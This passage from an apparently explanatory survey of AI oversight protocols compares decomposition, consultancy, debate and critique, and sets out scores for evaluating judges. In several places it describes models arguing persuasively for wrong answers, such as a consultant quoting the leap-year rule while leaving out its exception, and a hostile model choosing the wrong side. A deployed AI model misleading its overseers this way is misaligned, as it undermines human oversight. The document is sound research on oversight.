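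In a second series, people took turns at mathematical programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, taking about 47 hours in total, and solved four. Some of them could not have solved such puzzles alone, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from splitting the work. Ought called both series exploratory and drew almost no conclusions about whether decomposition works.

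### Splitting the assessment of an answer

The experiments that followed in 2019 resembled a debate. The judge chose between two answers to a question, such as what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read the review and could not misquote it. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a different judge, who chose between the two experts' replies in the same way and could ask further questions. The process ended only when judges chose answers without asking anything more.

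After several months, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants found it hard to invent good strategies for questioning the experts, and the strategies they found often suited only this game. Ought therefore moved to a simpler design, in which the argument was complete before any judge saw it.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested task decomposition using claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the simplest version, the case consisted of quotations from the review. In the longer version, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

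Each judge saw one step without the others. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step in the 49 cases that Ought analysed, making 2,722 judgements in total. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

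The researchers decided whether a step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold. For each version, they chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The table shows the results, with slightly different totals because a few claims have no usable data for the longer version.

| What the case contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
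|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Quotations seem to have helped, but the evidence that splitting helped is very weak. The longer version got 34 of 49 claims right and the shorter one 33 of 51, and Ought does not claim a difference between them. The researchers set the cut-offs after seeing the data, which makes the results in all three rows look better. The experts were Ought employees who knew the aim of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited the longer version.

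The experiment also had no condition in which one person read the whole case, as debate judges normally do. It compared a divided argument with a shorter argument and with no argument, so it cannot show whether judges did better or worse with the work divided than they would have done reading the whole case.

### Programs divided into functions

Task decomposition has helped people most clearly in programming. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. A model first split each program into smaller functions, each with a description of what it does, without changing the program's behavior. People then looked for the fault in the split version.

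The team wanted splits that actually helped, so they defined the value of a split by what happened when someone worked from it:

η(A<sub>d</sub>) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> eval(A<sub>d</sub><sup>t</sup>) dt

Here A<sub>d</sub> is the divided program, A<sub>d</sub><sup>t</sup> is the state of the repair after time t, and eval is the share of test cases it passes. A split scores highly if the person gets the program working early. The team recorded people's repairs and their comments on what had helped, and used these records to select five pairs of better and worse splits. They gave GPT-4 the pairs as examples and had it criticise a new split, revise it and choose the best version.

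Thirty Python programmers spent a total of 177 hours on 30 problems that GPT-4's programs had failed to solve. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads, and the other nineteen could manage medium problems but rarely hard ones. The three comparison conditions were the original program, a version mechanically split so that every loop and condition became its own function, and a version GPT-4 split without the examples.

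With the original programs, non-experts fully repaired 30% and experts 56.7%. With the new splits, non-experts fully repaired 63.3%, slightly more than unassisted experts, and experts repaired 90%. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of test cases passed. The new splits worked better than both other kinds. The mechanical split produced the most functions and the simplest ones but helped little, so splitting a task more finely is evidently not enough to make it easier to check.

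When people were shown two decompositions and asked to pick the more useful one without doing a repair, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given the examples, was right 78.1% of the time. Other researchers might therefore benefit from testing decompositions on actual judges before running a large comparison.

Participants in the human test repaired programs rather than judging them. Every program was wrong, so they never had to decide whether to accept one. They could also submit their code as they worked and see how many tests it passed, which a judge in a debate experiment cannot do.

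Models also judged whether programs written for problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems, were correct. GPT-4's accuracy on its own programs rose from 10.2% with the original program to 42.9% with the new splits. When the weaker GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's programs, accuracy rose from 6.1% to 22.4%. These figures are strangely low for a yes-or-no question. Only 18.3% of the 120 programs were correct, so a judge who rejected all of them would have scored 81.7%. The most likely explanation is that the accuracy covers only the 98 faulty programs, since ten of 98 is 10.2%. If so, the judges caught more faulty programs with the new splits, but the figures do not measure how many correct ones they rejected.

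### Checking an answer claim by claim

Since 2025, much of the work on splitting up an assessment has used model judges that list the claims in an answer and check each one. Whether this beats judging the answer as a whole depends on what might be wrong with the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partly supported.

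In one condition, the judge split the candidate answer into claims and checked each against the reference. In a second, it judged the whole answer against a short list of criteria, including correctness and completeness, and was told not to split it. In a third, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered each one. Each condition used a single call to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers. The partial answers contained only half of the answers needed.

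| Judge | Candidate split | Judged whole | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | not run |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims made every judge worse, because a list of claims doesn't show what the answer omits. With the answer split, Gemini Flash Lite recognised only 12.5% of the half answers as partial. Judging the whole answer was also better by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI, where the answers are long lists. But on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting was at least as accurate as judging the whole for all four judges, and significantly more accurate for two.

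The advantage of splitting the reference comes partly from the experiment's design. Zhang made the partial answers by removing half of the reference, so a judge who goes through the reference point by point does almost exactly the check that defines the label. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, splitting the candidate did slightly better than judging it whole. The judge also had a reference answer throughout. A weak overseer has none, so it can split only the candidate.

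Splitting the evidence has also given mixed results. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies judges that rule for or against a claim when the correct verdict is that the evidence conflicts. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without giving a verdict, and then decided with that list in view. Four judges corrected 42% to 55% of the cases in which they had wrongly picked a side. On one sample, however, the change removed 17 unjustified decisions for one side and added 11 unjustified findings of conflict. The judges became more likely to say that the evidence conflicted, but not much better at telling when it did.

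### Why decomposition is hard to add to a debate experiment

The first obstacle is the amount of work each question takes. Ought found that reading questions one person could answer in five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours when the work was divided. In the later game with two experts, one question led to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and was still unfinished after two months. Even the short arguments about film reviews needed about 32 judgements per claim in the longer version, because each argument had four steps on average and seven or eight people judged each step. At that rate, a task with 128 questions, as in Kenton and colleagues' study, would need about 4,000 judgements.

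The workers must also be different people, because someone who has judged one part of an argument knows more than they should when judging the next. Ought had to discard judgements for this reason. Model judges avoid the problem, since each call can start afresh, and they are far cheaper. But if one call does all the splitting and checking, as in Zhang's experiment, the judge sees everything, and the experiment no longer tests whether seeing only small pieces is enough to judge the argument.

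Ought found two ways to save work. People with the full text could answer the subquestions that seemed least informative, or the two experts could agree to follow one branch of the argument and concede the rest. The second method, like debate, examines only the disputed part of a question, so an experiment that used it would compare debate with a very similar method.

When an assessment is divided among workers, someone also has to combine their judgments, because each worker may have seen too little to give a verdict. Ought used a rule that a claim fails if any step fails. The longer the argument, the more likely this rule is to reject a true claim. If a true claim has four steps and judges independently pass each sound step 90% of the time, the claim passes only about 66% of the time.

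The result also depends on how strict the rule is. Ought reported three other combinations of percentile and threshold, which gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Comparing the best of these with a debate would mean comparing a tuned protocol with an untuned one. A fair test would use one set of questions to choose the rule and another to measure its accuracy.

Errors still build up when a person or a model, rather than a rigid rule, does the combining. In the book experiment, summaries of whole books were rated significantly lower than those for any single step, because the mistakes at each level remained in the final summary. The labelers could not easily have caught these mistakes, since Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level was itself a set of summaries. The effect was milder in amplification, where accuracy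 fell slightly with each further level of splitting because an answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below.

The most awkward problem is that the split itself may be wrong even when every part is correct. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) makes this point about systems that break a claim into subclaims, check each and combine the results. If the subclaims do not match the original claim, the system can reach the wrong verdict even if it checks every subclaim correctly.

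Simple decomposition is fairly reliable when the task is only to list what a text asserts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, and another 13 made sense only with the surrounding text. But listing a text's statements faithfully is much easier than producing subclaims that together settle a question.

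One of Ought's film claims shows how judges can fail at the harder job of checking whether subclaims together establish a claim. The claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, criticism of communism and controversial reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually pleased about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connected this pleasure to the politics, though together they seem to support the claim. The judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation stated what was missing.

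A model can also misread a small piece of text when the context that explains it is elsewhere. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand", and the wider chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The summarising model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues think some material may be impossible to split, such as a growing resentment that shows only in details too small for any chapter summary to include.

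A divided program can be tested against the original. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran both versions on the same test cases and rejected any split that behaved differently. About 99% of GPT-4's splits passed. Arguments about a film review, or about most of the questions used in debate experiments, cannot be tested this way, so a judge has to rely on someone noticing when the parts do not match the original argument.

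## Turning different interactions into one question for the judge

A small program is a convenient test case for comparing the kinds of help, because anyone can run it afterwards to check whether it is correct. Suppose a model has written the lines below and claims that they return True for every leap year in the modern calendar and False for every other year.

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
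```

The % sign gives the remainder after a division, so the program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. This works for every year from 1901 to 2099. It fails on 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. These lines are Program A, and a version that includes the rule about centuries is Program B. The judge has forgotten that rule and cannot run either program.

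| Kind of help | What the judge receives | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The claim and Program A | Right or wrong |
| Consultancy | The claim, Program A, a consultant's case for one verdict and replies to the judge's questions | Right or wrong |
| Debate | Programs A and B, with a debater for each | A or B |
| Critique | Program A and a note that it returns True for 1900 | A list of flaws, or a rating |
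| Decomposition | Four judges get one kind of year each (for example 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000) | Four part-answers, which a rule or a fifth person combines |

An unaided judge would probably try a recent year or two, get the right result and accept the program. A consultant defending Program A can argue, persuasively and truthfully, that the program is right for the birth year of everyone now alive. If the judge asks about exceptions, the consultant can reply with more years that work. In the debate, Program B's debater names 1900, so the judge has one fact to check. The critique supplies the same fact, perhaps alongside a complaint that the program gives an answer for 2023.5, which is not a year.

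Under decomposition, the judge who gets 1900 finds the failure. But whoever chose the four kinds of year must have known the rule about centuries. Someone who had forgotten it would have tested only years that are divisible by four and years that aren't, and Program A would have passed both tests.

### What else changes between the formats

If more judges catch the error with the debate than with the critique, debate may be the better protocol, or another difference between the two conditions may explain the result.

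The debate judge also sees Program B, which contains a condition about 100 and 400 that Program A lacks. Seeing that condition might remind the judge of the rule before anyone has argued. In a February 2026 report, Elasky and Nakasako checked for this effect by showing weaker model judges the proposed answers without the speeches. In nearly every experimental condition, the judges were at least as accurate as with the full debate or consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako conclude that any gain over direct answering came from seeing a stronger model's answers.

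The helpers may also know things that the judge cannot look up. Suppose they can read the calendar's rules and the judge sees only the passages they quote. The consultant can then quote the sentence about every fourth year and leave out the exception. A quotation checker would accept the quotation, since the words appear in the text. An opposing debater would quote the exception, and so would a critic who had the text. If the debaters can read the source and the critic cannot, the comparison would therefore mix the effect of the method with the effect of access to the source.

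The methods also differ in whether the judge can ask questions, and the evidence on whether questions help is mixed. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge questioned the consultant but only read the debates, because Khan and colleagues had found that questions did not improve debate. Elasky and colleagues dropped questions altogether after a preliminary test with one model showed no significant effect. In a small trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, questions seemed to do harm. They measured how much better an agent scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. A consultant whom the judge could question did worse on this measure than a single argument that the judge could not question, and worse than no help. They suspect that the conversation made their judge, GPT-4o mini, easier to manipulate. Decomposition consists of asking questions, so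 it cannot omit them.

The number of readers also matters, so the comparison needs to either give every protocol the same total effort, as Wen, Lou and colleagues did in their experiments, or report how much effort each protocol took.

Finally, the judges return different kinds of answers. If one judge chooses Program B and another writes down two flaws in Program A, we can't say which result is better.

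### Asking every judge whether one answer is right

The usual way to make these methods comparable is to give every judge the same answer and background material and ask whether the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues compared consultancy and debate this way. In both conditions, the proposer defends its solution and the judge accepts or rejects it, and debate only adds a critic. Critique fits this format without changes, and decomposition fits once a rule combines the answers to the parts into one verdict.

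The baseline changes too, because the judge in the repaired version assesses a stronger model's answer instead of working one out. Elasky and colleagues therefore use direct answering only to measure how hard the questions are. Their baseline for the protocols is a judge who sees the proposed answer but no argument. That judge already has some help, because knowing that a strong model wrote Program A is a reason to trust it.

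The conversion discards most of what critiques find. The complaint about 2023.5 is true, but it does not make the program wrong about any year. Program B has the same flaw, and a judge would give the same verdict on it with or without noticing. The loss is greater for work that is not simply right or wrong. The critiques in the experiments of Saunders and colleagues mostly found small omissions in summaries, and a summary that leaves out a minor character is still usable. A judge asked whether it is right must either ignore the omission or reject the summary because of it. A researcher can limit the comparison to tasks with definite answers, as Elasky and colleagues did with programs and logic puzzles, but this excludes the work for which people first wanted critiques.

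In a debate over one answer, the opponent can attack Program A without offering a program of its own, so it has no answer that can be attacked in return. This makes the opponent's job easier than in Irving and colleagues' game, where both agents commit to an answer. The researcher must also decide what the opponent does when the answer is right. An opponent told to attack Program B, which is correct, would have to invent a flaw, perhaps by claiming that the program fails on 2000. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree instead, which avoids invented flaws but leaves no disagreement when the proposer and the critic make the same mistake.

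Decomposition can no longer be used to produce an answer. If four people each worked out the correct result for one kind of year, together they would have written the rule in Program B. But if the only question is whether Program A is right, that rule is discarded and only the verdict "wrong" is kept. This comparison therefore excludes experiments in which people or programs built answers out of parts, such as the book summaries of Wu and colleagues.

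Some researchers have instead turned every task into a choice between two answers. Kenton and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions by keeping the correct option and one wrong option. Two answers suit a debate, and a critic can criticise both, as in the programming test of McAleese and colleagues. But with this format the judge always knows that one of the answers is right.

### When both answers are wrong

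Suppose a debate sets Program A against Program C, which treats no century year as a leap year. The debater for Program A can truthfully say that Program C rejects 2000, and the debater for Program C can truthfully say that Program A accepts 1900. A careful judge will believe both debaters and still have to choose one program. If developers train on that choice, they reward a wrong answer either way. In the logical form that Irving and colleagues use, the judge accepts only an answer that survives every objection, so the judge would accept neither program.

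In most debate experiments, researchers look up the right answer and assign it to one side, so the two sides are never both right or both wrong. An overseer who needs help cannot look up the answer, and when models write their own answers, both may be right or both wrong. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiments, two solutions written by GPT-5-mini were both correct in 82% of the programming rounds, and forcing a choice between them would have rejected a correct program each time. On a set of visual logic puzzles, both were correct in 44% of rounds.

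Elasky and Nakasako therefore let the judge rule that both answers were right or that both were wrong. This gave the judge a correct option in every case, but it seldom rejected both answers after hearing them debated.

Asking the judge about one answer at a time is a simpler way to remove the difficulty. Program A either does what its author claims or does not, so one of the two verdicts is always correct, and two debaters can still argue over which. A judge who rejects Program A is left without a program but has not endorsed a bad one.

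### Who chooses the side

As *Confirmation bias* explains, assigned consultancy has the practical advantage of giving the researcher as many sessions with a wrong consultant as with a right one, so a judge who believes every consultant scores only 50%. But it cannot show what happens when the judge knows the model's real answer and that the model is usually right.

Assigned stances are particularly unsuitable for measuring what a critic adds. Suppose one judge hears a consultant assigned to defend Program A, and another reads Program A with an honest critique. The second judge will probably do better, partly because of the critique and partly because the first judge's adviser was trying to mislead. If the consultant can say what it thinks, the two conditions differ only in the critic. Elasky and colleagues chose an open consultancy as their main baseline for this reason.

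The idea comes from Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, who had a more demanding procedure in mind. A model picks a side and argues for it, an evaluator says how likely that side is to be right, and the model is trained to make this number as high as possible. After training, the user simply takes the side that the model picks. Let c<sub>r</sub> be how convincing the model's best case for the right answer would be to this evaluator, and c<sub>w</sub> how convincing its best case for the wrong answer would be. A model that knows both numbers and wants a high reward will pick the right answer whenever

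c<sub>r</sub> > c<sub>w</sub>

even if it would rather mislead. If the two are equal, a hostile model can pick the wrong side every time, whereas a random assignment would be right half the time.

Roger adds that a model free to choose its side can reason before committing. For instance, it can run Program A on all four kinds of year and then argue for the result. A consultant with an assigned side gains nothing from a long calculation that may support the other side. Roger gave a 0.7 probability that open consultancy, with this training, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories.

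One reply to the post disputes the starting assumption. A non-expert judge might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible proof that it is irrational, so there is no reason to think that c<sub>r</sub> is larger when the judge hears only one of them. In a debate, the judge sees both proofs and can tell that one must be false. The condition probably holds in the leap-year example, because a judge who hears about 1900 can look it up, but whether it holds in harder cases is an open question.

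Kenton and colleagues tested open roles without the training. They reused their existing consultancies, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gives when asked directly. The consultant's own choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images. Judges tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. In the matching open debate, one debater defended the answer the model would have chosen and the other had to oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, judges did a little worse when the first debater was right and much better when it was wrong.

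Consultants who had chosen a wrong answer also fooled judges more often than consultants who had been assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, while random assignment also makes consultants defend wrong answers to easy questions. If so, assigning answers makes wrong ones look easier to catch than they are in practice.

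Open consultancy has its own weakness, since high accuracy may show only that the consultant is good at the task. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are usually truthful, OpenTrust would beat any protocol with a weak judge despite providing no oversight. In their check on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Open consultancy is still the fairer comparison for a critic, provided that the researcher separately reports how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

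### Whether a model can stand in for the human judge

Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. used only models as judges, so their results matter for human oversight only if people respond to help in a similar way. Carro, Mester et al. (2026) gave the same kind of debate to both human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The experiment used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, and the false one is that it funded research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, who each spoke three times in at most 100 words. Nothing was hidden from the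 judge. Each person saw one session and chose between the two statements before and after it.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and barely changed among those who had a consultancy, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, respectively. At those sizes, the difference between the groups is less clear than the separate results suggest. After the sessions, the debate group was about nine points ahead, with a standard error of between seven and eight points. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain could have come from people giving up a wrong belief and then guessing.

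Two other groups also read a debate and gave an answer before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 51.97% to 62.99% in the group that went on to talk with other people, and from 50.48% to 54.29% in the group that went on to talk with two models. Neither rise is significant after correction for multiple tests, but accuracy rose in all three groups, from about 48% to about 59% overall. A benefit of roughly ten points for people seems likely.

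The discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. A vote among people who had read the debate did better. It was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.28% when votes were weighted by confidence. Using several readers per question can therefore raise accuracy under any protocol.

The models began from a very different position, as the percentages of correct choices show.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
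|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30 | 57.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The paper's title is too strong, since one weaker model did improve. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%.

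Carro and colleagues think the models gained little because they had probably seen the facts in training. A debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. To bring the models closer to the human starting point, the researchers told half of the model judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. This lowered accuracy before the debate to 50–54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained about ten points from the debate and GPT-4o seven, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from the given point of view and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

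In the hidden-text experiment of Khan and colleagues, by contrast, human and model judges both gained 28 points from debate, and neither could have known what was in the stories. A model seems to be a reasonable substitute for a person when both lack the same information, but a poor one when the model already has it. Any of the larger models in the table would surely know the leap-year rule about centuries and reject Program A without help. An experiment with such a judge would therefore show no benefit from debate or critique, while a person who had forgotten the rule might benefit from both.

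Researchers can guard against this by measuring the judge's accuracy on the same questions before any help, as Carro and colleagues did, and by choosing questions on which the model and people have similar accuracy before help. Carro and colleagues' materials are limited because they wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them. They also didn't test critique or decomposition, so it is unknown whether people would gain more than models from either.

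## Scores that all the protocols can share

When every judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time, each verdict is a true positive (TP, accepting a right answer), a false positive (FP, accepting a wrong one), a true negative (TN, rejecting a wrong one) or a false negative (FN, rejecting a right one). The usual scores combine the counts of these four outcomes in different ways, and they can rank two judges differently.

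### Accuracy, false positives and macro-F1

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores. The F1 score for right answers is high only if the judge accepts most of the right answers and little else. The F1 score for wrong answers does the same for rejections:

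F1<sub>right</sub> = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1<sub>wrong</sub> = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1<sub>right</sub> + F1<sub>wrong</sub>) / 2

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 80 of them are right. Judge A accepts everything. Judge B accepts 66 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 80 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 20 | 8 |
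| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 0 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 0 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 40% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.889 | 0.857 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.522 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.444 | 0.689 |

Judge A is the more accurate of the two but useless as an overseer, because it accepts everything, which anyone can do without reading. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 to avoid this problem. Consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and when most answers are right, a judge who always agrees will still have high accuracy.

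They also argue that the two kinds of error do unequal harm in training. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. That is a reason to report the false positive rate separately, but other scores are still needed because a judge who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero. Judges also differ in which error they tend to make without help. On the logic puzzles, unaided Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers, while unaided Gemini 3 Flash accepted too many wrong ones. The same gain in macro-F1 can therefore come from correcting opposite errors.

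### How the share of right answers changes the ranking

If the same two judges see equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Judge A still accepts everything and scores 50%. Judge B still accepts 82.5% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, so it scores 71.25%. With these error rates, Judge B is more accurate than Judge A whenever fewer than about 77% of the answers are right.

The share of correct answers varies widely between experiments. In a debate between two supplied answers, exactly half are right. Every program in the main tests by McAleese and colleagues had a known bug, so none was right. The proposers in Elasky and colleagues' study solved between 61% and 74% of their problems, and the consultants who chose their own side in the study by Kenton and colleagues were right 71% to 88% of the time. Judge A would score anywhere from 0% to 88% on these materials without changing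 its behaviour, so an accuracy figure from a debate test cannot be compared with one from a critique test.

When a judge chooses between two answers, picking the wrong one means accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, so the false positive rate equals the error rate and macro-F1 equals accuracy. Reporting accuracy alone, as Khan and colleagues did with their 88% and 78%, therefore loses no information.

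For verdicts on single answers, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend another score in *Balanced Accuracy*. It averages the judge's success on right answers and on wrong answers:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

This gives Judge A 50% and Judge B 71.25% whatever the mixture of right and wrong answers, but macro-F1 changes with it. Reducing the number of right answers from 80 to 50 lowers Judge A's macro-F1 from 0.444 to 0.333 and raises Judge B's from 0.689 to 0.709.

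A change in how common a fault is can reverse the ranking of two judges by macro-F1. Collot and colleagues describe two judges who look for a fault present in 8.3% of 1,000 cases. The first catches 76% of the faulty cases and correctly clears 85% of the others, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). If half the cases were faulty, the first judge would also score higher on macro-F1, by about 0.80 to 0.74.

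Their reason for preferring balanced accuracy is that developers often use a judge to compare models. Suppose one model is right more often than another by some margin. The difference that the judge reports is the true difference multiplied by

TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN)

which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For Judge B the multiplier is 0.425, so a model that is really ten points better looks about four points better. For Judge A it is zero, and all models look equally good. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as this multiplier.

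In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulated judges had error rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%, so about half were worse than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy could therefore be larger or smaller among real judges.

The problem is less serious within a single well-designed study. Elasky and colleagues gave every protocol the same answers from the same proposer, so the mixture could not favour one protocol by accident. It still matters when readers compare datasets. If researchers publish all four counts, readers can calculate whichever score they need.

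### Accuracy when the help is right and when it is wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to separate the cases in which the help was right from those in which it was wrong. Let a be the share of cases in which the help is right, R the judge's accuracy in those cases, and W the judge's accuracy in the rest. Then

accuracy = aR + (1 − a)W

A judge with R = 90% and W = 30% is accurate 60% of the time if a coin toss assigns the consultant's side (a = 0.5). If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 88% of the time (a = 0.88), the judge's accuracy rises to about 83%, even though the judge is no harder to fool.

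A low W does not prove over-reliance, because the questions that defeat the helper are often harder for everyone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online raters to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with and without an AI assistant. On the sentences about which the assistant was least confident, raters working alone were right 71.3% of the time where the assistant's verdict was right and 61.5% of the time where it was wrong. The researchers therefore measure over-reliance as a fall below unaided raters on the same sentences:

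over-reliance = W<sub>unaided</sub> − W<sub>aided</sub>

Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance as 1 − R, the share of cases in which the assistant was right and the rater was wrong. This is not on the same scale as over-reliance, because only over-reliance is measured against unaided raters. They add that an assistant with a wrong verdict may still have found sound evidence, so W can include cases in which most of the help was good.

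Another approach is to ask for an answer before the help and again after it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios of this kind, both limited to cases in which the person at first disagrees with the advice:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch when they were wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong.

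Carro and colleagues recorded answers before and after each session, so their data would allow this. But asking for an initial answer may itself change how much people rely on the advice. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on advice less when they have to decide before seeing it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds limited research on whether they are valid across domains.

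In consultancy, it is clear whether the help was right. A critique is right if the critic's verdict on the answer is correct, and inventing a flaw in a right answer should be counted separately from missing a flaw in a wrong one. For decomposition, researchers can check whether all the part-answers were correct. Debate is harder to score because one side is always right. Kenton and colleagues solved this by treating one debater as the lead and checking whether the lead had chosen the right side.

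### Flaws found per answer

Critique studies usually count flaws:

valid flaws per answer = valid flaws reported / answers examined

Someone has to decide which complaints are valid. If researchers planted the flaws, they can also calculate the share of them that the judge found.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more closely when comparing critiques of the same program than when scoring critiques in isolation, so the team used only the comparisons. It summarised them as Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If two critics have ratings E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, the chance that a contractor prefers the first is

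1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>2</sub> − E<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

An Elo rating ranks critics against each other. A critic with a 100-point lead over another is preferred about 64% of the time. The rating cannot be converted into a judge's accuracy.

The number of flaws a judge finds can't serve as a shared score unless a rule turns flaws into verdicts. Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, finds the real flaw in each of the 20 wrong ones, and invents a flaw in each of the 80 right ones. The judge has found every real flaw, but if the rule is to reject any answer with a reported flaw, the judge rejects all 100 answers and its accuracy is 20%.

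The table sets out what each score requires and where it is of little use.

| Score | What researchers must record | Where it does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A verdict and the correct verdict | Critique or decomposition with no final verdict |
| False positive rate | Verdicts on wrong answers | Choices between two answers, where it equals the error rate |
| Macro-F1 | Verdicts on right and wrong answers | Choices between two answers, where it equals accuracy |
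| Accuracy split by the help | The helper's position and whether it was right | Direct answering, except as a baseline, and debate without a lead side |
| Flaws per answer | A list of flaws and a check on each | Consultancy, where the only speaker defends the answer |

### The agent score difference

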